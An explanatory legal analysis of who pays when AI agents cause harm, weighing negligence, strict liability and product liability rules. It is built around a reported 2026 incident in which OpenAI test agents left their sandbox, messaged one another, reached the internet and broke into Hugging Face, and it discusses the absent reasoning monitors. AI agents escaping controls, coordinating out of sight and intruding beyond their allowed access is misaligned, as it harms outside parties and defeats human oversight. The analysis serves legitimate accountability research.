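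In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that ordinary negligence law can handle agents. His main reason is that a developer can foresee that its agent will make errors and roughly what damage they will do, even if it cannot say which error will come next. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, can foresee a collision. Courts already deal with this kind of uncertainty in medicine, where a careful doctor still loses patients, by asking whether the risk was acceptable to take. On this view, a careful developer tests the agent for its intended use, warns those who deploy it about its limits, makes it possible for people to supervise it, and keeps logs.

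Herbosch assumes that agents perform specific tasks, so the danger is clear from the task. He accepts that this may change as agents become more capable, and one episode in OpenAI's technical report suggests that it has. On 8 May 2026, during training, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that relied on online files it could not open, so it tried to break through the restriction on its internet access. An intrusion is not an obvious danger of filling in a spreadsheet. ExploitGym is a much easier case for Herbosch, because it was plain from the task itself that models might break into the wrong software.

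Herbosch claims only that negligence is workable. He would prefer liability without fault for victims who never chose to rely on an agent.

### The Hand test

The best-known way to decide how much care is enough comes from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The owner is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

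B < P × L.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer already has software that monitors the agents its own staff use for coding. Extending the monitor to internal security tests would cost $400,000 a year, mostly for compute and for people to answer the alerts. Without the extension, there is a 5% chance each year that agents will escape from a test and cause outsiders $20 million in losses, so the expected loss is $1 million a year.

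No monitor catches everything, so its cost should be compared with the loss it would prevent. If the monitor would stop four escapes in five, it would cut the chance of harm from 5% to 1% and the expected loss from $1 million to $200,000. A developer is careless if it could save outsiders $800,000 a year by spending $400,000 and chooses not to.

The result would be different for a developer that had never seen an agent leave a sandbox and reasonably put the chance at 1%. The monitor would then save outsiders only $160,000 a year, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. With these numbers, the monitor is worth its cost once the chance of an escape exceeds 2.5%. A report that agents have got onto the internet could easily raise a sensible estimate from 1% to 5%. Leaving out the monitor would then be careless, even though its cost and the damage from an escape had not changed.

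Pausing a test can cost even less. Suppose a one-week pause costs $50,000, and staff who have just seen agents misbehave estimate a 1% chance of harm to outsiders that week. If that harm would amount to $20 million, the expected loss is $200,000. That is more than the pause would cost, so they should stop the test.

L is the loss to everyone the developer puts at risk. If agents cost 1,000 website operators $500 each, L is $500,000, even if none of them would bother to sue. The monitor would also make the developer's own systems safer, which offsets some of its cost.

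The formula has limits. Judges usually instruct juries to consider a reasonable person's conduct rather than the formula, and Keating argues that courts should not trade physical injuries against costs. P, the probability of harm, is the hardest number to estimate. Herbosch (2025) concedes in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that the test is difficult to apply to systems as complex and unpredictable as agents, and that victims know much less about these systems than developers do.

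In New South Wales, the Civil Liability Act 2002 similarly requires courts to consider the probability of harm, its likely seriousness, the burden of precautions, and the social value of the activity that created the risk. The last factor could help an AI developer, because testing what a model can do before releasing it benefits the public.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI had several chances to revise its estimate of the danger before July. The first came in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared service inside the company's network. By 26 May some had used the same service to reach the internet. OpenAI says that around that time an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and saw internet access that the rules did not allow.

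Agents had already been active on Hugging Face by then. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes findings by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. He found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and sent the site unusual files from 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no sign that they succeeded. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found any link to the July break-in. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event in its August report, though the researchers thought the activity went further than the report described. The discovery is evidence of what OpenAI's staff might have learned if they had followed up what the internal team saw. It doesn't show what they knew in May, because Wiedermann-Moeller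 made it in September.

The second warning, on 27 June, was more specific. A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were exchanging messages and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and on 6 July they told the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

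OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or understand how significant it was. Even if this is true, it is a weak defence in negligence, because the claimant only has to show that the company should have known. A company may also be careless if it doesn't pass its own warnings to the people who decide whether to restart a test.

The missing safeguards also matter, some more than others. Leaving out the filters is defensible because a filtered model would refuse the test. That reason doesn't justify leaving out a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks wrong, since monitoring a test need not change its result. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent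 of OpenAI's loss of control*, four people familiar with the company's procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data.

OpenAI also left out the instructions and surrounding software that steer its products. When it later ran ExploitGym with the production versions of both, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI made this comparison after the incident, and its technical report describes the experiments as preliminary.

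OpenAI published two assessments of its response to the warnings on 26 August. In its summary, it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and in the technical report, that they "could have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, noted the difference and argued that a developer cannot dismiss models messaging each other or getting online. A claimant would certainly quote the summary, and American courts generally allow a party's own public statements as evidence against it. But OpenAI qualified both statements with the words "with the benefit of hindsight", and a jury is supposed to judge breach without hindsight.

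There is little independent evidence about the earlier warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The decision to let the June test continue fell outside that period, so the public account of it comes mostly from OpenAI.

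### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI's best defence is that a reasonable developer would not have expected what happened. A spokesperson called it "an unprecedented incident" in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The technical report describes the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled other agents. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws, and the flaw that let them out in July differed from the ones staff had just blocked. Staff had also responded to the 4 July failure much as a careful company would, by shutting down the service, repairing it and warning its maker.

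This is a serious defence to any claim that OpenAI should have predicted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face. But a claimant need not go that far, because the relevant danger was that agents would leave their sandbox and get into other people's systems. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had seen agents break the rules by reaching the internet. The point about unknown flaws is also weaker than it looks, because a developer that tests how well its models find security flaws has to expect them to find some in the sandbox. By 7 July, OpenAI knew that agents had defeated the service meant to keep them off the internet.

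The claim therefore looks weakest for May, when one team had seen something odd and nobody had reported harm to an outsider. It is much stronger for 27 June, when staff had traced the activity to a particular test and could have easily stopped it. The decision to resume on 7 July without a monitor is probably the claimant's best point. OpenAI might still persuade a jury that its staff reasonably believed they had fixed the problem, especially if internal records from that week show that they checked.

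### Later improvements and industry custom

OpenAI has since made many changes. It now requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning in all training runs and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It has also tightened its sandboxes and restricted their internet access.

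OpenAI's changes after the accident are weak evidence that it should have made them earlier, because people learn things from an accident that they had no reason to know before. The English judge Baron Bramwell complained in 1869 about the assumption that because the world grows wiser with age, it must have been foolish before. Treating every repair as an admission of fault would also make companies hesitate to make repairs while a lawsuit was possible, which would leave future bystanders less safe.

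In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 likewise prevents a claimant from using precautions taken after the harm to prove negligence, and section 1151 of California's Evidence Code does the same in that state's courts. The federal rule lets the claimant use them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Under the New South Wales Civil Liability Act, a later precaution does not by itself create liability or amount to an admission.

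None of these rules protects OpenAI from evidence about safeguards it already had. It had monitors on its coding agents before the break-in, so a claimant can use them to show that monitoring was possible and affordable without mentioning its later reforms.

OpenAI could also point out that other developers had similar trouble. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable because it suggests which precautions are practical and what they cost. If hardly any developers monitored their internal tests in July 2026, a jury might hesitate to call OpenAI careless for not doing so.

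But a developer can follow industry custom and still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American east coast. Working radios would have brought them a forecast, but most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device that is already available. Abungu similarly argues that an AI design is not reasonable merely because every laboratory uses it. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta could even hurt OpenAI's case by making the danger look more foreseeable. That would depend on whether OpenAI knew of such incidents before July.

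### Causation

The claimant must next show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm. In ordinary cases this only has to be more likely than not. Herbosch notes that it can still be difficult to show with AI, because even a well-made agent sometimes does damage, and the claimant has to show that better training or supervision would have avoided this particular damage.

OpenAI has made that easier for Hugging Face than for most victims. It says that its current monitoring, if running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This statement is better evidence of causation than of breach of duty, but it has two gaps.

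One gap is that the statement concerns the monitoring OpenAI had in August. The company had improved its monitors for its investigation so that they were better at detecting the behaviour it was looking for, and a monitor available in early July might have missed some of it. The other gap is that an alert has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Staff had an alert on 27 June and let the test run. A claimant can reply that ignoring a clear alert would also have been careless. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a doctor who did not come when called, Britain's House of Lords accepted that a defendant cannot escape liability by saying it would have done nothing, if doing nothing would also have been negligent.

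Some courts relax the standard of proof when a doctor's mistake has reduced a patient's chance of recovery. Suppose an intrusion costs a bystander $1 million and a monitor would have had a 40% chance of preventing it. Under the ordinary rule, the bystander recovers nothing, because the monitor probably would not have prevented the intrusion. If a court instead compensated the lost chance, the bystander would recover $400,000. Herbosch suggests extending this approach to AI, but American courts have mostly limited it to medical cases.

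The California case *Haft v Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) could be more useful. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required. No one saw what happened. The state's supreme court made the motel prove that its failures had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Abungu cites the case to support easing the claimant's burden where the defendant's conduct has made proof difficult. An absent monitor resembles an absent lifeguard because either could have provided evidence of what happened. The argument is weaker if the developer has kept complete logs and the bystander can get them.

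A claimant who proves that negligence caused the harm must also show that the link is not too remote, which American courts call proximate cause. The claim can fail if the type of harm was unforeseeable, if it came about through an extraordinary chain of events, or if the victim was outside the range of people at risk. An intrusion is the type of harm to expect from escaped agents that had been working on intrusion tasks. Hugging Face was also a likely victim, because it hosts the kind of datasets in which agents might look for answers. The route was unusual, since it ran through other people's exposed credentials and a customer's open interface at Modal. But Herbosch thinks other people's carelessness will seldom free a developer from liability if the developer's own negligence allowed that carelessness to do harm.

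The operator of DseWiki has a harder case, because a developer that worries about break-ins may not think of thousands of unwanted posts on a small public website. But agents had been leaving notes for each other in OpenAI's shared service since 12 May, and an internal team had noticed by the end of May. The flood of edits began on 16 June. By then, anyone who had understood the notes and knew that agents could get online might have guessed that the agents would use public websites in the same way.

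### Damage

A negligence claim requires damage, however careless the defendant was. The person whose storage account the agents used may have lost nothing, and if so would have no negligence claim even if they could prove every other element.

Because the break-in hurt nobody and broke no machines, a court may class Hugging Face's clean-up costs as pure economic loss, which negligence law often leaves the victim to bear. Many American courts reach that result by holding that the defendant had no duty to prevent such a loss. Hugging Face could therefore prove that OpenAI's carelessness led to the break-in and still recover nothing in negligence.

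## Strict liability: paying for harm without fault

Strict liability makes a person pay for harm whether or not they took reasonable care. A bystander would not have to argue about what OpenAI's staff should have noticed in June, and liability would also cover escapes that no reasonable precaution could have stopped.

Strict liability differs most from negligence when the developer was careful. The developer in the earlier example reasonably put the chance of an escape at 1% a year and left out the monitor. If agents then escape and cause $20 million in losses, the developer was not negligent, so outsiders bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would pay. It would still have no reason to buy the monitor, which costs more than it saves. But running the tests would now carry an expected cost of $200,000 a year, and a developer that valued them at less than that would stop. So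 strict liability mostly changes who bears the losses that remain after reasonable care, and how much dangerous activity takes place.

### The argument from fairness

The moral argument begins with the developer's role in creating the risk. If OpenAI had not run its tests, no agents would have searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. But nearly everything people do puts someone at risk. In *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that action is unavoidable and usually benefits the public, so the law should let victims bear accidental losses unless someone else was at fault.

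In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American legal philosopher George Fletcher argued that victims have a right to compensation when the risk that hurt them was greater in degree than, and different in kind from, any they imposed on the defendant. He called such a risk non-reciprocal. A pilot whose aircraft falls on a house has imposed one, because the people below never put the pilot in comparable danger. Under his theory, a driver hurt by another driver should still have to prove carelessness, because two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally.

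The operator of DseWiki fits this description well, since a dormant wiki poses no danger to OpenAI. Hugging Face is a less obvious case because technology companies increasingly run agents that could damage one another's systems. As more of them do so, they start to resemble drivers on a shared road, which may one day defeat claims between AI developers. For now, a company running an ordinary coding agent imposes far less risk than a thousand unfiltered agents working on intrusion tasks.

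Fletcher's account is not full strict liability, because he would excuse a defendant whose ignorance of the risk was unavoidable. OpenAI described the incident as "unprecedented" and could use that description to claim this excuse. That claim would be hard to sustain, because an internal team had seen agents online in May.

Bystanders also never agreed to the risk, even if they knew about it. Pedestrians know that cars can hit them, but nobody infers that they have agreed to pay for their own injuries. The same reasoning applies to people who connect a server to the internet knowing that attackers will try to break into it.

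The developer benefits from the agent. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam traction engine burned an English farmer's hay. Bramwell, an appeal judge, held that the owner of a dangerous machine should pay for the damage out of the machine's earnings. If the earnings can't cover the damage, he held, the machine harms the public and should not run.

The best objection to Bramwell is that many of the benefits of an activity go to people other than the developer. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that it is inefficient to make developers bear all the costs of an activity when they cannot collect all its benefits. Suppose a security test is worth $3 million to the developer and $10 million to everyone else, because it shows which software needs repair. The test also carries an expected loss to bystanders of $5 million. Society gains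 $8 million if the test goes ahead, but under strict liability the developer would cancel it, because it would expect to pay $5 million in damages for a test worth $3 million to it.

Supporters of strict liability would have the government subsidise such work. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decisions about particular capabilities, and that a legislature is unlikely to design one precise enough to do so. This is a fair point about incentives, but it is no reason to make Hugging Face fund a public benefit. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside questions of justice between developer and victim, arguing that they may matter less than preventing harm when the risks are enormous, but the break-in at Hugging Face was not on that scale.

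Herbosch calls the developer the "least cost avoider", the party that can best reduce the risk, because it chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread their cost through its prices. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anat Lior, who takes a similar view and adds that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share of the liability. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, makes the same point using British law on self-driving vehicles, which moves liability away from the person in the car once the car drives itself.

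Sometimes the victim could have prevented the harm more easily than the developer. Replacing an exposed password takes minutes, and people may not bother if someone else will always pay for the damage. Strict liability can account for this. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* reduces a careless claimant's recovery even when the defendant is strictly liable. Most of the known lapses in July were by Hugging Face's users and Modal's customer, so they are a poor reason to deny Hugging Face itself compensation.

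This section argues that the developer should pay even if it was careful. The usual example of liability without fault is *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), a Minnesota case. A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves drove it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The state's supreme court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay anyway, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

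*Vincent* shows that a person can act reasonably and still owe compensation. It is a weaker precedent for accidents, because the crew knowingly used the dock to protect the ship. The court indicated that the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had simply thrown the ship against the dock. According to OpenAI, its staff did not know that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The facts would be much closer to *Vincent* if a developer learned that its agents were on someone else's servers and let them continue in order to finish a valuable test.

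Tilley (2023), in *Just Strict Liability*, offers a reason that does not depend on a deliberate choice of this kind. Tilley argues that people owe one another a kind of attention that only humans can give. Someone who hands the task to a machine withholds that attention, and should pay for the resulting harm even if handing it over was reasonable. Tilley's examples are self-driving cars, robot journalists and facial recognition. The argument applies fairly well to agents, since a human tester would probably have stopped after realising the servers belonged to another company.

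A practical objection to strict liability is that a developer that must pay for every accident may run fewer tests such as ExploitGym. This risk is greatest if strict liability covers tests but not released models, because a developer could then reduce its liability by releasing sooner. A rule covering both would avoid this, but it would have to distinguish what an agent did on its own from what a user told it to do. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner goes on to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would think the developer should pay for that if it was not at fault.

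### Abnormally dangerous activities

English judges adopted a form of strict liability in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Rylands had a reservoir built to supply his cotton mill. Water escaped through old shafts beneath it and flooded Fletcher's mine. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) explains that Rylands had to pay although he did not know the shafts led to the mine. In the lower court, Justice Blackburn had held that a person who keeps on his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" does so at his peril.

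An agent trained to break into servers seems to fit those words, but English courts have since narrowed the rule. *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) required the type of harm to be foreseeable, though not the way it came about. *Transco v Stockport* (2003) limited the rule to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and to claimants with an interest in the land affected. A company that lost confidential code would struggle to show such an interest. Australia's highest court went further in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994) and absorbed the rule into negligence, so the rule would not help Services Australia.

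UK Human Rights Blog says English judges might create a broader strict liability for escaped agents, because the systems are so opaque that a claimant may be unable to prove what went wrong. It considers this unlikely, since most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim. Trespass to goods might cover some of the rest, but no English court has yet applied it to an unintentional intrusion into a database.

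Strict liability for AI is more actively discussed in the United States, where many states already impose it for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to a neighbour's dynamite or pet tiger, whose owner must pay for injuries even after taking every precaution. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues that the doctrine suits AI because developers admit that they do not know what their systems can do. After the Hugging Face incident, Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) proposed applying it to the testing and use of advanced models, partly so that judges and juries would not have to work out what reasonable care means in a new field.

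Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* imposes strict liability for activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, provided the activity is not "one of common usage".

The risk of testing agents with attack skills has been foreseeable since at least July 2026. It is less clear whether the risk remains when developers take reasonable care. Porcaro thinks it does, because safeguards on such complex systems are bound to be imperfect. There have been many incidents. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other groups against five AI companies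 in California, alleges that the companies came to investigate thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. But a large number of incidents shows that reasonable care is not enough only if the companies were taking it, and the incidents could equally be the result of carelessness across the industry.

American claimants may plead negligence and strict liability in the alternative, but Hugging Face would have difficulty using the same evidence for both. OpenAI's statement that its present monitoring would have raised an alarm before the breach is some of the best evidence for negligence. It also suggests that ordinary precautions can control the danger, which weakens a strict liability claim under section 20.

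Whether an activity is in common usage depends on how broadly a court describes it. More than a billion people use AI, and under a comment in the Restatement, something can be in common usage even if only a few companies supply it, as with electricity. But few organisations run large groups of unfiltered agents on intrusion tasks, so the narrower description favours the bystander. Ramakrishnan expects such activity to become more common as more developers acquire models with dangerous capabilities, and notes that courts have usually refused to apply the doctrine to people who merely sell dangerous things. That refusal would not protect a developer testing its own model, because the developer is carrying on the activity itself.

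Even if both conditions are met, section 20 makes the defendant pay only for physical harm, which means injury to people or damage to land and tangible belongings. Hugging Face suffered neither. Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally excluded financial loss and data theft, and hopes that courts will extend it or that state legislatures will act. California's courts have generally used the six factors of the older Second Restatement, which are more flexible but also concern harm to people, land and belongings. One factor is the activity's value to the community, so the argument about public benefit would be relevant there too. For now, the doctrine would be most useful to somebody hurt when agents disabled a hospital or a power station.

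### Product liability

In most American states, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if the injured person did not buy the product. *Elmore v American Motors* (1969) established that this liability covers bystanders in California. A nearly new car, allegedly with a faulty drive shaft, crossed into oncoming traffic and hit another car, killing a woman inside. The state's supreme court held that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker.

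*Elmore* states the case for bystanders clearly, but it concerned a car that had been sold. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability covers only products a company has sold or otherwise distributed, so it generally doesn't cover harm from models a developer uses internally. That probably rules out a claim over the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI does sell a version of the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test version lacked the public version's filters, so a court could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had not sold or distributed the version that caused the harm.

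Strict liability is more useful when a company has sold the agent. If a travel firm's booking agent got into a hotel's private reservation system, the hotel could argue that the developer had sold a defective product. The hotel would first have to persuade the court that software is a product. A federal court in Florida accepted this for a chatbot in *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), but American courts have not settled the question.

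The hotel would also have to show a defect. Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, such as a cracked bottle. Herbosch explains that most harmful AI outputs come from training and therefore count as design defects. Courts commonly judge these by comparing the design's risks with its benefits, which is close to a negligence test. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect so that developers would be strictly liable for it. In California, once claimants show that the design caused the harm, the standard jury instruction already requires the manufacturer to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

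The European Union's newer law, Directive 2024/2853, covers software, including AI, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not apply to the events of July. Each member state must write the directive's rules into national law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and the claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain.

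Any natural person can claim under the directive, including someone who never bought or used the product, although UK Human Rights Blog describes it as protecting only consumers. Companies and public agencies cannot claim. The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Hugging Face would therefore get nothing under it even if the same thing happened next year. A person pictured in a leaked image could claim only if the exposure made them ill. If agents erased pages from a volunteer's hobby website, the volunteer might recover the cost of restoring them, but probably not payment for weekends spent deleting posts.

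Europe excludes unreleased models from strict liability less clearly than America does. The directive counts a product that has not been on the market as "put into service" when someone first uses it commercially in the EU, and it treats a company that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer. An AI company running an unreleased model in a European office could arguably fall within those definitions. It is uncertain whether a security test counts as commercial use, and a test run entirely outside the EU would not qualify.

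Unless a member state has chosen otherwise, makers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence suits AI developers, who would certainly try it if their agents did something new.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have been more useful to companies. It would have covered claims by businesses as well as individuals, and let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to establish fault, so it was not a strict liability law. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, after member states and the European Parliament showed no sign of agreeing on it. A company harmed by an agent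 in Europe must therefore rely mainly on each country's general law.

Britain offers bystanders less. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not treat software as a product and does not benefit businesses. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, has developed the fullest argument for strict liability for AI. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts ask only whether the developer should have taken another precaution. If no known precaution would have prevented a model's unexpected behaviour, the developer owes nothing, however dangerous it was to build or release the model.

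Ramakrishnan disputes this as an account of the law. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, the British judge Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. A jury could likewise find that a reasonable developer would not have released the model. This answers Weil's most extreme cases, but it doesn't help a bystander who is harmed even though running the agent was reasonable, which is the situation strict liability exists for.

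Weil's other concern is harm too large for any developer to pay for or insure. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) and later work propose punitive damages to make developers take account of such risks before a catastrophe happens. Suppose a kind of test has a 10% chance each year of causing an intrusion that costs $5 million, and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year. A developer worth $50 billion could pay only a twentieth of the damage, so its own expected loss from the catastrophe is only $5 million a year. Adding $950 million in punitive damages for each ordinary intrusion would make the developer bear the other $95 million, because intrusions happen on average one year in ten.

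These figures are invented, but they show how far the proposal departs from present law. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer would not normally owe them. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. Here the ratio would be 190 to 1. The proposal would also give a huge sum to whichever bystander happened to suffer the intrusion, so Weil suggests that legislatures divert part of the money to an AI safety fund. The plan also includes compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk by Weil (Harvard College, 2026).

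Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by raising the cost of insuring against injury. Geistfeld leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so courts may take notice. The warning seems to matter more for customers than for bystanders, because customers pay for a developer's insurance through the prices it charges.

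Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also deals better with ruinous risks, since a developer can avoid ruin by proving that it took care. In one of the article's examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance.

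Under strict liability, moving from the basic to the advanced programme would cost the developer $40 million and save it only $25 million in expected liability. Under negligence, the move could save it $50 million if a jury accepted the advanced programme as reasonable. But a jury probably shouldn't, because spending another $150 million on the comprehensive programme would spare the public a further $800 million in expected losses. The developer wouldn't choose the comprehensive programme under either rule, because that could never save it more than $50 million. The example therefore gives negligence only a small advantage, and is a better argument for regulation that applies before any harm occurs.

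Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation is urgently needed. An article by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors gave tort law a supporting role until regulation arrived. Weil (2024) later took the opposite view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

### Whether liability discourages looking for dangers

Ramakrishnan's most troubling argument is that every kind of liability can discourage a company from investigating its product's dangers. An investigation creates records that may help victims prove what caused their harm. The records may also show that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages, so the company may save money by not investigating. This matters especially for AI, because outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover what their models might do.

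Strict liability can give a developer a reason to look for weaknesses when negligence does not. Suppose a $300,000 study would reveal a weakness that costs $200,000 to repair, and the repair would cut the yearly chance of a $20 million loss to outsiders from 5% to 1%. The study and repair would cost $500,000 and prevent $800,000 of expected losses a year. A strictly liable developer would have to pay for those losses, so it would save money by doing the study. Under negligence, a developer that could pass off its ignorance as reasonable would pay nothing, so the study would save it nothing. Courts can reduce this problem by holding that a reasonable developer would have done the study, but they would first have to learn that it was worth doing.

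This advantage depends on victims being able to trace the harm. If only half of them could, the developer's expected saving would fall to $400,000 and the study would no longer be worth its cost. Strict liability also gives a developer more reason to keep the harm from being traced, because a claimant has to prove little besides causation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between offering a model through its own servers, which can keep records of use, and publishing it for anyone to download, which makes an attack harder to trace. Choosing the riskier method without a good reason could count against the developer under negligence but not under strict liability.

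So strict liability probably makes a developer more willing to look for dangers in private and less willing to tell a victim what it finds. Under negligence, OpenAI's message to Hugging Face raised the question of whether OpenAI was at fault. Under strict liability, the message would have been close to an admission that OpenAI owed compensation, and under Weil's proposal OpenAI might also have owed punitive damages many times larger than the loss. Fault would also remain relevant if courts continued, as Ramakrishnan expects, to award higher punitive damages against developers that knew of a danger.

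In an online discussion, Weil accepted a related criticism that developers might work hard to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. In response, he proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the best way of preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. A court would then have to estimate how much that precaution would have reduced the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

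Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and failed to discover or disclose the incident. A developer that kept quiet would then risk owing more than if it had come forward. These damages could be combined with either kind of liability.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If an agent did something that would be a crime or a deliberate tort for a human, a jury could find the developer careless on that evidence alone. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Either would help Hugging Face, which could point to the intrusion itself, but a developer that had taken reasonable care would still owe nothing. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some purely financial losses when an agent's conduct closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That change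 may matter more to Hugging Face than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

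## Which losses the law will compensate

Bystanders harmed by agents have so far lost mostly money and time, and negligence law seldom compensates either loss unless someone was also physically injured or their property was damaged. Other laws cover some of these losses, but each defines loss differently.

### Pure economic loss

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) shows how small the difference between this and recoverable loss can be. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The metal in the furnace lost value, and the factory could not process four more batches while the power was off. The Court of Appeal awarded £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit the factory would have made on it. It refused the £1,767 of profit lost on the other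 four batches, although the contractors could have foreseen that loss as easily as the other two.

California's leading case concerns a gas leak near Los Angeles that began in October 2015 and lasted about four months. Some 15,000 people moved out of the area, and local businesses lost their customers. None of the businesses that sued claimed injury or property damage. Justice Cuéllar (2019) wrote for a unanimous state supreme court in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* that the gas company had no duty in negligence to protect the businesses from lost income, even if its carelessness caused the leak.

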